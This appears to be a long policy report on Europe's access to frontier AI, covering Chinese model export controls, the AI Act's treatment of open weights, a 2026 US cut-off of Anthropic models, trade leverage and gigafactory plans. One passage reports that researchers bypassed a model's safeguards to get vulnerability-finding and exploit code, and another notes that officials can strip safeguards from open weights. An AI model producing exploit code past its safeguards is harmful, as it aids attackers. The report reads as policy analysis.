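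The draft would restrict the export of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). That is about three times the total size of DeepSeek-V3. Models that are already open-source would stay outside the controls, and publishing a new one would qualify for an automatic licence. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson on other forms of access:

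| How a European customer gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not controlled |
| As a lightweight version on the customer's device | Not controlled |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, with an automatic licence available |
| Installed locally abroad | Controlled |

A private installation, which gives a European company the most independence, would therefore need the most permission from Beijing, unless the developer had published the weights. A company could keep using the API without that permission, but it would then depend on the provider every day.

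The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, concludes that Beijing is not closing off the supply but is making clear that it could. This seems right, because an automatic licence puts little burden on a developer today, but the ministry would have a procedure in place if it later decided to refuse licences.

### How the AI Act applies to open weights

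The AI Act treats Chinese providers the same as other foreign providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the market, even if the developer charges nothing and has no office in Europe. The developer's obligations depend on the model's licence and on whether the model has systemic risk.

| Model | Technical documentation and EU representative | Copyright policy and training summary | Safety duties under Article 55 |
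|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence, no systemic risk | Exempt | Required | None |
| Restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Required | Required | None |
| Systemic risk, any licence | Required | Required | Required |

A model qualifies as open only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its developer publishes its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or that require large users to ask for permission. Alibaba released some older Qwen models on terms that required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for a separate licence, so those versions would not qualify. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such limit.

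The Act sets no parameter count above which a model automatically has systemic risk, although Huxiu's article says that frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters have it whatever their licence. DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten times that size but, on the estimate given earlier, used only a third of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Because the model is open and below the threshold, DeepSeek has only the two copyright-related duties for it, and has until August 2027 to meet them.

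The Commission could still designate such a model for its capabilities or its reach. Reach will be hard to show, because the Act's presumption counts registered business users, and people who download weights do not register with the developer. Capability is the better ground because officials can test it.

If a model does have systemic risk, the developer's authorised representative in the EU checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and responds to the AI Office. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the office why. This gives officials a contact in Europe, provided the developer accepts that it must appoint one.

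A European company that only runs a downloaded model does not become its provider. If it retrains DeepSeek-V3, it reaches the threshold for becoming one, a third of the original compute, only after about 5 trillion tokens of further training. Chinese developers don't always publish enough to work this out. If the original figure is unknown and the model has no systemic risk, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ FLOP instead. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, the limit is:

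3.3 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 150 billion tokens

Few companies fine-tune on anywhere near that much text, so the developer of the original model usually remains the only provider, even though it may be in Hangzhou and not know who has modified its model.

As an exception, if the developer clearly excludes the EU, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's provider. Tencent excludes the EU in its licence for several Hunyuan models. A European software firm that ignored the exclusion would breach the licence and take on the duties of a provider.

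### A model already on European servers

Suppose the AI Office finds that an open Chinese model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, and thousands of European companies already have copies. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer could delete its upload and release a safer version, but it could not delete the existing copies, and nobody would have to install the replacement. Khawam (2026) makes the same point about American export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, though he thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints.

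Fines are a weak threat against a developer with no revenue or property in Europe. They might work against Alibaba, which sells cloud services to European customers, but much less well against a company that only uploads model files. The AI Office could turn to the repositories that host the model, but copies would still circulate elsewhere.

National authorities can act against products built on the model. If a recruitment tool runs on Qwen, its maker will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, and an authority could then take the tool off the market if it breaks them, whatever Alibaba does. These powers protect job applicants but do not stop a criminal from running the same model on a rented server, so for the worst misuse the EU depends on ordinary criminal law and better defences.

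Member states have so far acted mainly against DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, and in July the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration. The Italian and German objections do not apply to a copy of the model that runs on a European server and sends no data to China.

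The Commission has not publicly taken any measure against a Chinese developer under the AI Act. It did not name the companies that received its August requests, so some may have been Chinese. Leading Chinese developers have also not signed the voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral.

EU agencies have begun testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure (Ofonagoro, 2026, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*). *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) describes the aim as learning what different models can and cannot do, as part of a wider effort to strengthen Europe's response to AI-enabled cyberattacks. The one advantage that open weights give a regulator is access without the developer's permission, and these tests use it, though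 they are not enforcement. Officials can download GLM-5.3, remove its safeguards themselves and warn European users about what they find, whereas for GPT-6 Astra they need OpenAI to grant access or have to compel it.

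## The American cut-off of 2026 and Europe's bargaining power

The US government can forbid American developers to sell their models in Europe. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The controls lasted 18 days.

### Which models, and who lost them

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in the Project Glasswing programme, for defensive cybersecurity.

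The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models |
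| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected partners using Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Mythos 5 |

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were exempted on 26 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could regain access.

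ENISA may not have had access before the cut-off. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the agency among those cut off, but also reports that Anthropic had still been negotiating to give it access. The second account is more likely, because Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes the access ENISA received in September as something Anthropic had promised three months earlier. By September there was also a version 5.1, which the agency could not use.

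OpenAI's case was milder. Axios's *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), and it ended after 13 days. It delayed access for most Americans too, rather than singling out foreigners.

### The grounds and the legal power

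The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One of these models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so an American export order cannot keep it from foreigners.

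Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. But the letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anonymous sources also described a fear that a China-linked group might use the same method to reach Mythos.

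The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

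- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- Section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia

The second is a strange basis for a worldwide ban, since such a ban also covers users that are not Chinese intelligence services, such as a bank in Frankfurt. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never gets the weights or the source code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it power over such access.

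The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form that a computer runs) is not an export, even though a skilled person could partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by contrast considers the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

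These doubts give Europe little protection. Anthropic obeyed the letter on the day it arrived. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court could hardly have acted fast enough to matter. Congress could also settle the main doubt in the government's favour by passing the bill.

### Why it ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also agreed to conditions set by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, these required the company to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic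 also promised American agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

Politics probably helped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump said afterwards that he no longer saw the company as a security threat. Some outlets also credited industry complaints and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground.

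Europe's contribution is hard to find. Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* reports that, two days after the order, the Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission later held talks with the White House. But all of Lutnick's reported conditions concerned Anthropic and the American government. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

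The cut-off did little practical damage to Europe, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could return to a slightly older model. A longer ban on a model that hospitals or grid operators had used for a year would do much more harm. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The blueprint for access

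The EU's main response came on 7 July, in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the Commission promised a "European Blueprint for structured access", which it and ENISA are to write by the end of 2026. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, member states and other EU institutions had been pressing for a strategy since April, when Anthropic launched the first Mythos model.

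The blueprint is to set criteria for which European organisations should get models with advanced hacking skills. It will cover EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers, and it will include security conditions so that access does not itself create a danger. Developers would tell the EU early about planned programmes for trusted users, and organisations with access would share what they learn.

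This addresses a real problem, because developers have been choosing their trusted partners by unpublished criteria, and a European power company has no obvious place to apply. A list of vetted organisations would also remove one excuse for serving Europeans last. But the blueprint will place no new obligations on developers, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the whole plan has no legal force.

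The plan also promises "contingency measures" for when a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model. At best, these could make the loss bearable, for example by requiring critical services to keep a tested substitute. In most cases the substitute would be an older American model or an open-weight one running in Europe. The Commission already urges defenders to use open models to find vulnerabilities.

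Finally, the Commission will explore joint procurement, in which member states buy access to a model together. A single large customer could insist on notice before a withdrawal, continued use of older versions and the same terms as American customers, but it could not require a company to break American law. Joint procurement would therefore have helped ENISA much more if Anthropic caused its three-month wait than if the American government did.

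### Guaranteed access or a European champion

The Decoder reported in June that some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, written between May and September by contributors who had seen the cut-off, mostly takes the second side. It argues that Europe will need guaranteed access to the most capable models to do well in a world transformed by AI. It also covers building such models in Europe, but gives this less attention because of the cost, which the Commission puts at hundreds of billions of euros.

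The argument is sound on cost and timing, since Europeans need good models now and a domestic one would take years to build even with the money. Its weak point is the assumption that access to American models can be guaranteed. The US government cannot switch off a European model, so access to an American one is a cheaper substitute only if something forces that government to keep its commitments even when it would prefer not to.

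Running an American company's model in a European data centre would not guarantee access, because American law would still bind the company, which could disable the model remotely. If a European operator held the weights, it could keep running that version whatever the American government ordered. But sending the weights to Europe would be a much clearer case of an export than answering prompts, and the American government would have to permit it in advance. It might do so for an older model but is unlikely to for the newest one, given how much effort developers put into preventing the theft of weights. Guaranteed access to the newest models therefore depends on what Europe could offer the United States or withhold from it.

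### The European market

About 450 million people live in the EU, and American AI companies want to sell to them. The bluntest way to use this market as leverage would be to shut American products out until access returned. The Commission's power to withdraw models under the AI Act is a poor tool for this, because a court could annul a withdrawal ordered as a bargaining move. Shutting American products out would also deprive Europe of the American models it still had.

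Public spending is easier to use as leverage. Governments could favour suppliers that promise Europeans equal treatment, though they would have to accept somewhat higher prices and fewer bidders. This would give American companies a reason to lobby their own government against the next ban. It might work in a dispute about commercial advantage.

The June order suggests that the threat of lost European sales would work less well in a dispute about security. The order cost Anthropic the sales of its best model everywhere, including in the United States, while the company was preparing to go public. The loss of European sales alone would probably not have deterred a government willing to accept that.

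The next order could also meet less resistance in America. The 2026 order hurt American customers only because Anthropic had no way to separate them from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig has advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and how to block them. Once companies can do that, the government could cut off Europeans without affecting Americans.

American retaliation could reach well beyond AI. The Record cites Commission figures that give European providers about 15% of Europe's cloud market, down from roughly 29% in 2017, while three foreign companies have more than 70%. Those companies would lose a lot if relations broke down, which gives Europe some protection. But a European hospital that stores its records on an American cloud could not move them in the weeks such a dispute might last.

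### ASML

The Dutch company ASML is Europe's hardest asset to replace. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make Nvidia's AI chips, so every leading American developer depends indirectly on ASML.

To use ASML as leverage, the Dutch government would have to refuse export licences. The Commission cannot do this because member states issue the licences. The Netherlands would therefore be risking its most valuable company on behalf of 26 other countries. The refusals would first affect factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which had done nothing to Europe. ASML would lose sales, and Europe would soon be short of AI chips as well.

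A ban on new machines would also work slowly, because the installed ones would keep printing chips. It would limit how fast manufacturers could expand, but American developers might not be affected for a year or more. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would hurt sooner, but every customer would also learn that relying on ASML carries a political risk. China is already spending heavily to develop its own machines, and the United States and its allies would have reason to do the same.

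Washington could respond quickly because ASML makes essential parts of its light source in San Diego, and the United States claims authority under its export rules over foreign machines that contain enough American technology. Each side could therefore stop the other's production. So far, the United States has used this mutual dependence more effectively than Europe has. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to license exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China.

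That history also suggests that Europe would do better to use ASML as an offer to Washington than as a threat. American governments have repeatedly asked for more Dutch cooperation in keeping advanced chip-making out of China. The Netherlands and the Commission could make further cooperation part of an agreement that includes access to models. This would cost ASML some Chinese sales and might provoke Beijing.

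### Sites and electricity

American developers need sites for data centres and power to run them. European governments could offer land, grid connections and fast permits in return for benefits such as computing capacity reserved for European customers during a shortage. The Nordic countries have the most to offer because they have plentiful low-carbon electricity and a cool climate.

Elsewhere the offer is less attractive. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. In several countries, new data centres wait years for a grid connection. Governments that put a foreign AI company ahead in the queue would also have to justify that decision to factories and households.

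The United States could respond by encouraging its companies to build in the Gulf states, which also want them, or by limiting chip exports to Europe. It nearly did the latter with a rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 member states. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect.

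Data centres would still be worth having, since a European developer might one day use their computing power. But they give Europe little leverage, because a company can serve Europe from Virginia and a government that seized a data centre's chips would not have the model.

### Trade measures

The EU's strongest legal tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state into a particular decision. It allows the EU to respond with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts and restrictions on intellectual property.

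The June order probably did not meet that test. Its stated purpose was to stop misuse of a model, and the United States asked the EU for nothing. If the United States withheld a model until the Commission dropped an investigation of OpenAI, the instrument would fit that case well.

Even then, the procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine the case, and national governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. That adds up to about six months before any countermeasure, ten times as long as the whole June episode. To react faster, the EU could only threaten countermeasures.

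The EU would also find it hard to choose a target for retaliation. In 2024 it sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States and bought about €330 billion, so it has more exports to lose in a tariff war. It buys more services from the United States than it sells there, which makes American digital services the natural target. But European companies rely on those services, and taxing or restricting them would raise costs in Europe first. German carmakers and Irish drug companies would then expect American tariffs, and their governments would be voting on whether to go ahead.

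### American pressure on EU digital rules

The United States has already linked trade and technology to Europe's digital laws. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security with American requirements. The United States said it would "endeavor" to facilitate the exports. Four days later, Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

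The United States kept up the pressure that winter. In November Lutnick, who would sign the Anthropic letter seven months later, told EU ministers in Brussels that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital legislation, from entering the country.

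Most of these complaints concerned laws on online platforms and competition, not the AI Act. But the Commission is now considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the June order gave Washington a new way to respond. Instead of banning a model outright, it could ask the company to release it in Europe a few months later than elsewhere, as a security precaution. The EU would struggle to prove that this was retaliation.

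Enforcing its rules less strictly in exchange for access would be a bad trade for the EU. The Commission would give up its power to inspect models in return for a promise that the current president or a later one could withdraw by letter. The concession would also show the US government that threatening to cut off access works.

### How much leverage this amounts to

Negele and colleagues judged Europe's leverage to be limited. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, is more hopeful about what Europe can do with its strengths.

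The June episode supports the first judgement when a cut-off is sudden and made on security grounds. Market and trade measures work too slowly, using ASML as leverage is too dangerous, and data centres do not give Europe control of the model. Britain's experience suggests that a close alliance with the United States does not help much either.

The hopeful view is more convincing for negotiations that take years. American companies want European revenue and sites, and the American government wants help with export controls on China. In exchange, Europe could reasonably ask for notice before a restriction, continued access to the previous model, and the same treatment for vetted European defenders as for American ones. Equal treatment would have let European partners return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic wants any government power to block models to follow a transparent process set out in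 law, so Europe would have at least one American ally in asking for published criteria.

Such an agreement would make access more reliable without guaranteeing it, because any American administration would keep an exception for national security. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) described the cut-off as a further step towards normalising such interruptions. If that is right, Europe also needs a substitute good enough to limit the damage. A system one generation behind the best American model would be enough to keep most hospitals and companies working, but defenders facing attackers with the newest model would still be at a disadvantage.

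## European plans to build frontier AI

Mistral is the European company closest to offering a substitute for American models. Its best model, Mistral Large 4, scored less than half as high as the leading American model on the October index. A hospital that lost its American model could switch to Mistral's or download a Chinese one. Both would be much weaker, though the Chinese model would be slightly better than Mistral's.

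### Mistral and the public supercomputers

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. In September 2025 the company raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. These sums are large for a European start-up but small beside the capital spending of Meta, which reported about $72 billion for 2025, or the equivalent of Mistral's 2025 funding round about every ten days.

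The EU and participating countries also buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has installed twelve. Two of them, JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, can perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Nineteen "AI factories" offer computing time and support to researchers and small companies.

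Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel considered this network unsuitable for training large models. Martens (2024), in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, pointed out that its designers had science in mind and that the computers had no more than a few thousand AI chips. JUPITER has since weakened that objection, because it has about 24,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, a training run at the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk would take:

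10²⁵ ÷ (24,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1 million seconds, or 12 days

Europe could therefore already train a model that the AI Act presumes to carry systemic risk, if scientists gave up JUPITER for two weeks. A training run fifty times larger would take about 20 months. A developer also needs chips for the many experiments before the final run and for answering customers' requests afterwards. JUPITER cannot provide this computing capacity on a commercial scale.

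### Seven gigafactories

The gigafactories are the EU's main response to this shortage. The Commission announced them in February 2025 and had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites by June, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave February 2026 as the earliest date for the tender, which opened on 30 July.

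The tender has two lots. The table combines funding terms from ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, chip numbers from the Dutch industry network Holland High Tech, and deadlines from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI chips per project when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
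| EU money per project, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The EU's contribution adds up to:

4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion

Member states match that sum, bringing public money to the advertised €10 billion. The Commission expects private investors to add another €20 billion. But Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed as of July. The EU's phase-one payments equal that amount. Most of the rest depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not agreed.

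The budget has already delayed the project. Bidding was due to close on 12 November, but a week earlier EuroHPC JU extended the deadline to February for the four smaller sites so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the wider delay to a dispute between governments over how much the next budget should spend on competitiveness. Under the original timetable in *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (EUbusiness, 2026), winners would sign contracts in 2027 and start operating within 18 months. The first sites may therefore not open until late 2028.

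Some companies doubt the business case for the gigafactories. Public bodies will buy some of the computing time, but the operators have to find other customers for the rest. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, objects that the tender promises too little use of the capacity (Bernhard, *Ausverkauft*). Telekom does see demand for AI computing and is doubling the number of chips at its Munich site, which is sold out. In early December, Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos reportedly left a consortium led by the builder Hochtief (Seyfferth, 2026, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*). Other bidders remain, including a Nordic-Baltic group of five companies, among them Nokia and Telia, according to a November report (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

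If all seven sites opened at their minimum size, they would have 600,000 chips in total. Martens cites a report that Meta had the same number in 2024. The European chips would be newer and each would do more work, but they would arrive about four years later and serve users across the continent. The expected €30 billion (about $33 billion) covers several years and is less than half of what Meta spent in 2025. Meta told investors in January to expect at least $115 billion of capital spending in 2026.

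It is also unclear who in Europe would use so many chips for training. In *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, Juijn and Janků welcomed the gigafactories but warned that few European companies besides Mistral had the experience to make full use of them. The sites would not end Europe's dependence on the United States either, because the Commission's letters of intent for chip supply are with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The US government could block further deliveries, though it could not easily switch off chips already installed.

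### The Frontier AI Initiative and the cloud law

The gigafactories provide computers but no organisation to train a leading model on them. The European Frontier AI Initiative could fill that gap. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch it in early 2026 as the world's best-funded non-profit AI project. It would develop more capable and more reliable models, and hand successful ones over to private investors.

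In July 2026, the Commission was still sorting experts' recommendations for the initiative. In its announcement that month, it mentioned no budget, director or training run. The Commission has also started a competition, the "frontier AI grand challenge", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

The Commission wants the Cloud and AI Development Act to make data centres easier to build and to help European cloud companies compete, as part of an effort to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity. The Act belongs to the wider push for technological sovereignty that the Commission set out in June. The National's *EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026) gives a figure of €200 billion in private investment for that push. The Parliament and the Council must adopt the Act before it can speed up permits.

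### What the AI Office's experts advised

The AI Office asked outside experts what the Frontier AI Initiative should do. Developers, investors and researchers applied through an open call and could submit written statements, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The forum met on 23 April 2026 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not reveal who said it. The findings, published on 15 July, draw on contributions from more than 100 experts and do not represent the Commission's official position.

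The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive. They argued that private investment drives frontier AI, so Europe should start by making itself attractive to investors rather than by building a public laboratory. Their most urgent priorities for the next two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to run it. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer law on training data, and measures to attract and keep talent. Some added that governments should back a few high-risk projects.

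On access, the experts called models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute" for the best ones. They recommended that Europe work out what leverage it has and cooperate with trusted partners facing similar constraints. The Commission's summary doesn't name any partners, but CFG suggests Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as partners in the Frontier AI Initiative. All three could bring researchers and money.

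The advice is useful but not neutral, because the European developers and investors who took part would benefit from cheaper computing and easier access to capital. Anonymity makes it impossible to separate their views from those of academics with less at stake. The time window also conflicts with the schedule for the gigafactories, which may not open until it has closed.

### Why Europe fell behind

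The right plan depends partly on what caused Europe's lag. Many executives and American officials blame regulation, and some evidence supports them. Martens cites several studies finding that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reduced investment in consumer online services. He also writes that Meta held back its most advanced models in Europe after Ireland's data protection authority questioned its use of public posts for training. The AI Office's experts also listed legal uncertainty about training data among the barriers.

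The AI Act is a much weaker explanation for Europe's lag. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, when Europe was already far behind. Investors may have anticipated the law, but it applies equally to American companies that sell in Europe, and they built leading models anyway. Japan and Canada have no comparable law, yet neither has a developer near the frontier. On the earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best developer outside the United States and China came from the EU, which had the strictest rules.

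A shortage of capital explains more of Europe's lag. By Martens' figures, the EU attracted only about $2 billion in AI venture funding in the first half of 2024, or 6% of the total. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* blames finance ministers for protecting national control over capital markets, which makes it harder to pool savings across borders.

But merging Europe's capital markets would not be enough, because investors also need to expect a return. Martens argues that Europe lacks the markets that make a frontier model profitable. Training is a large fixed cost, and Google, Meta and Microsoft can spread it over search, advertising and office software that they already sell worldwide. OpenAI had no such products when it started, but it had Microsoft as a partner. A European start-up has no domestic partner of that size, so it turns to American companies for computing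 power and customers.

Europe's expensive electricity is a disadvantage against China as well as the United States, according to a Commission report cited in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), but the effect on a data centre is smaller than it sounds. Suppose 100,000 chips each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and power costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour in Europe:

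100,000 × 1.4 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 ≈ $123 million a year

At Martens's figure of $30,000 per chip, the chips alone cost $3 billion. The extra power bill is about 4% of that each year. This reduces profits but would not stop a well-funded company, though waiting years for a grid connection might.

Europe educates a significant share of the world's AI researchers, but many leave for the United States, where companies pay more and have more chips. This loss of talent is therefore partly a result of Europe's lag in frontier AI, and it also makes the lag worse.

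Small markets and scarce capital are the most convincing explanations for Europe's lag in frontier AI, and each reinforces the other. Data protection law probably made the lag somewhat worse. Repealing the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models would save Mistral some paperwork, but it would still lack a customer base like Google's.

### A pooled public project

The boldest response is for governments to build a frontier laboratory together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025) argue that a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources other than the two leaders, could produce frontier models. They cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. A group of countries might be able to pay for a leading model every year, which no single European country or company can do.

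The case for acting soon is that frontier models keep getting more expensive to develop. According to CFG, the cost of developing one grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while Martens uses an estimate of about 2.5. At these rates, a two-year delay would make building a frontier model 6 to 12 times as expensive. CFG also thinks a non-profit could prioritize reliability over quick releases because it would face less commercial pressure.

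CERN and Airbus are not very encouraging precedents for a European frontier laboratory. CERN can use an accelerator for decades without a competitor releasing a better one every few months. Airbus did compete with an American leader, but it took more than 30 years to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries. A frontier laboratory would have to raise money again for each generation of models, while member states argued about where to put it. CFG itself recommends avoiding decisions by consensus.

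A public laboratory would also need customers. Martens accepts that public funds might replace private equity, but does not think they can replace a market for the finished model. Governments could buy some of the output for hospitals, schools and armed forces, though they would be tempted to require its use even where a better model was available.

Security would add to the cost. Juijn and Janků want one gigafactory to meet "Security Level 4", a standard from the research organisation RAND for protection against well-resourced attackers. They say no leading developer had reached that level. Without this protection, a foreign state could steal the weights of a frontier model that Europe had paid for.

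These objections are strong against a project to match the leaders, but weaker against one that aims to stay a generation behind them. The model it produced would cost much less and could serve as the substitute Europe lacked in June, though it would not satisfy anyone who expects AI to start improving itself soon.

### Other technical approaches

Europe could instead try to make the leaders' advantage in computing power less important. Today's leading models mostly rely on training very large networks on enormous amounts of data. If another method worked with much smaller networks and far less data, a small laboratory with good ideas could compete. Commercial developers have less reason to look for such a method because they earn money by improving what already works. One private attempt is AMI Labs in Paris, which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded to build models that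 learn how the physical world behaves.

The Frontier AI Initiative could fund such work, and CFG sees reliability as a promising goal. A model whose reasoning engineers could inspect would be valuable in a factory or a ministry even if it scored lower on general tests. It would also help with building adequate safeguards against loss of control, a problem the Code of Practice leaves open.

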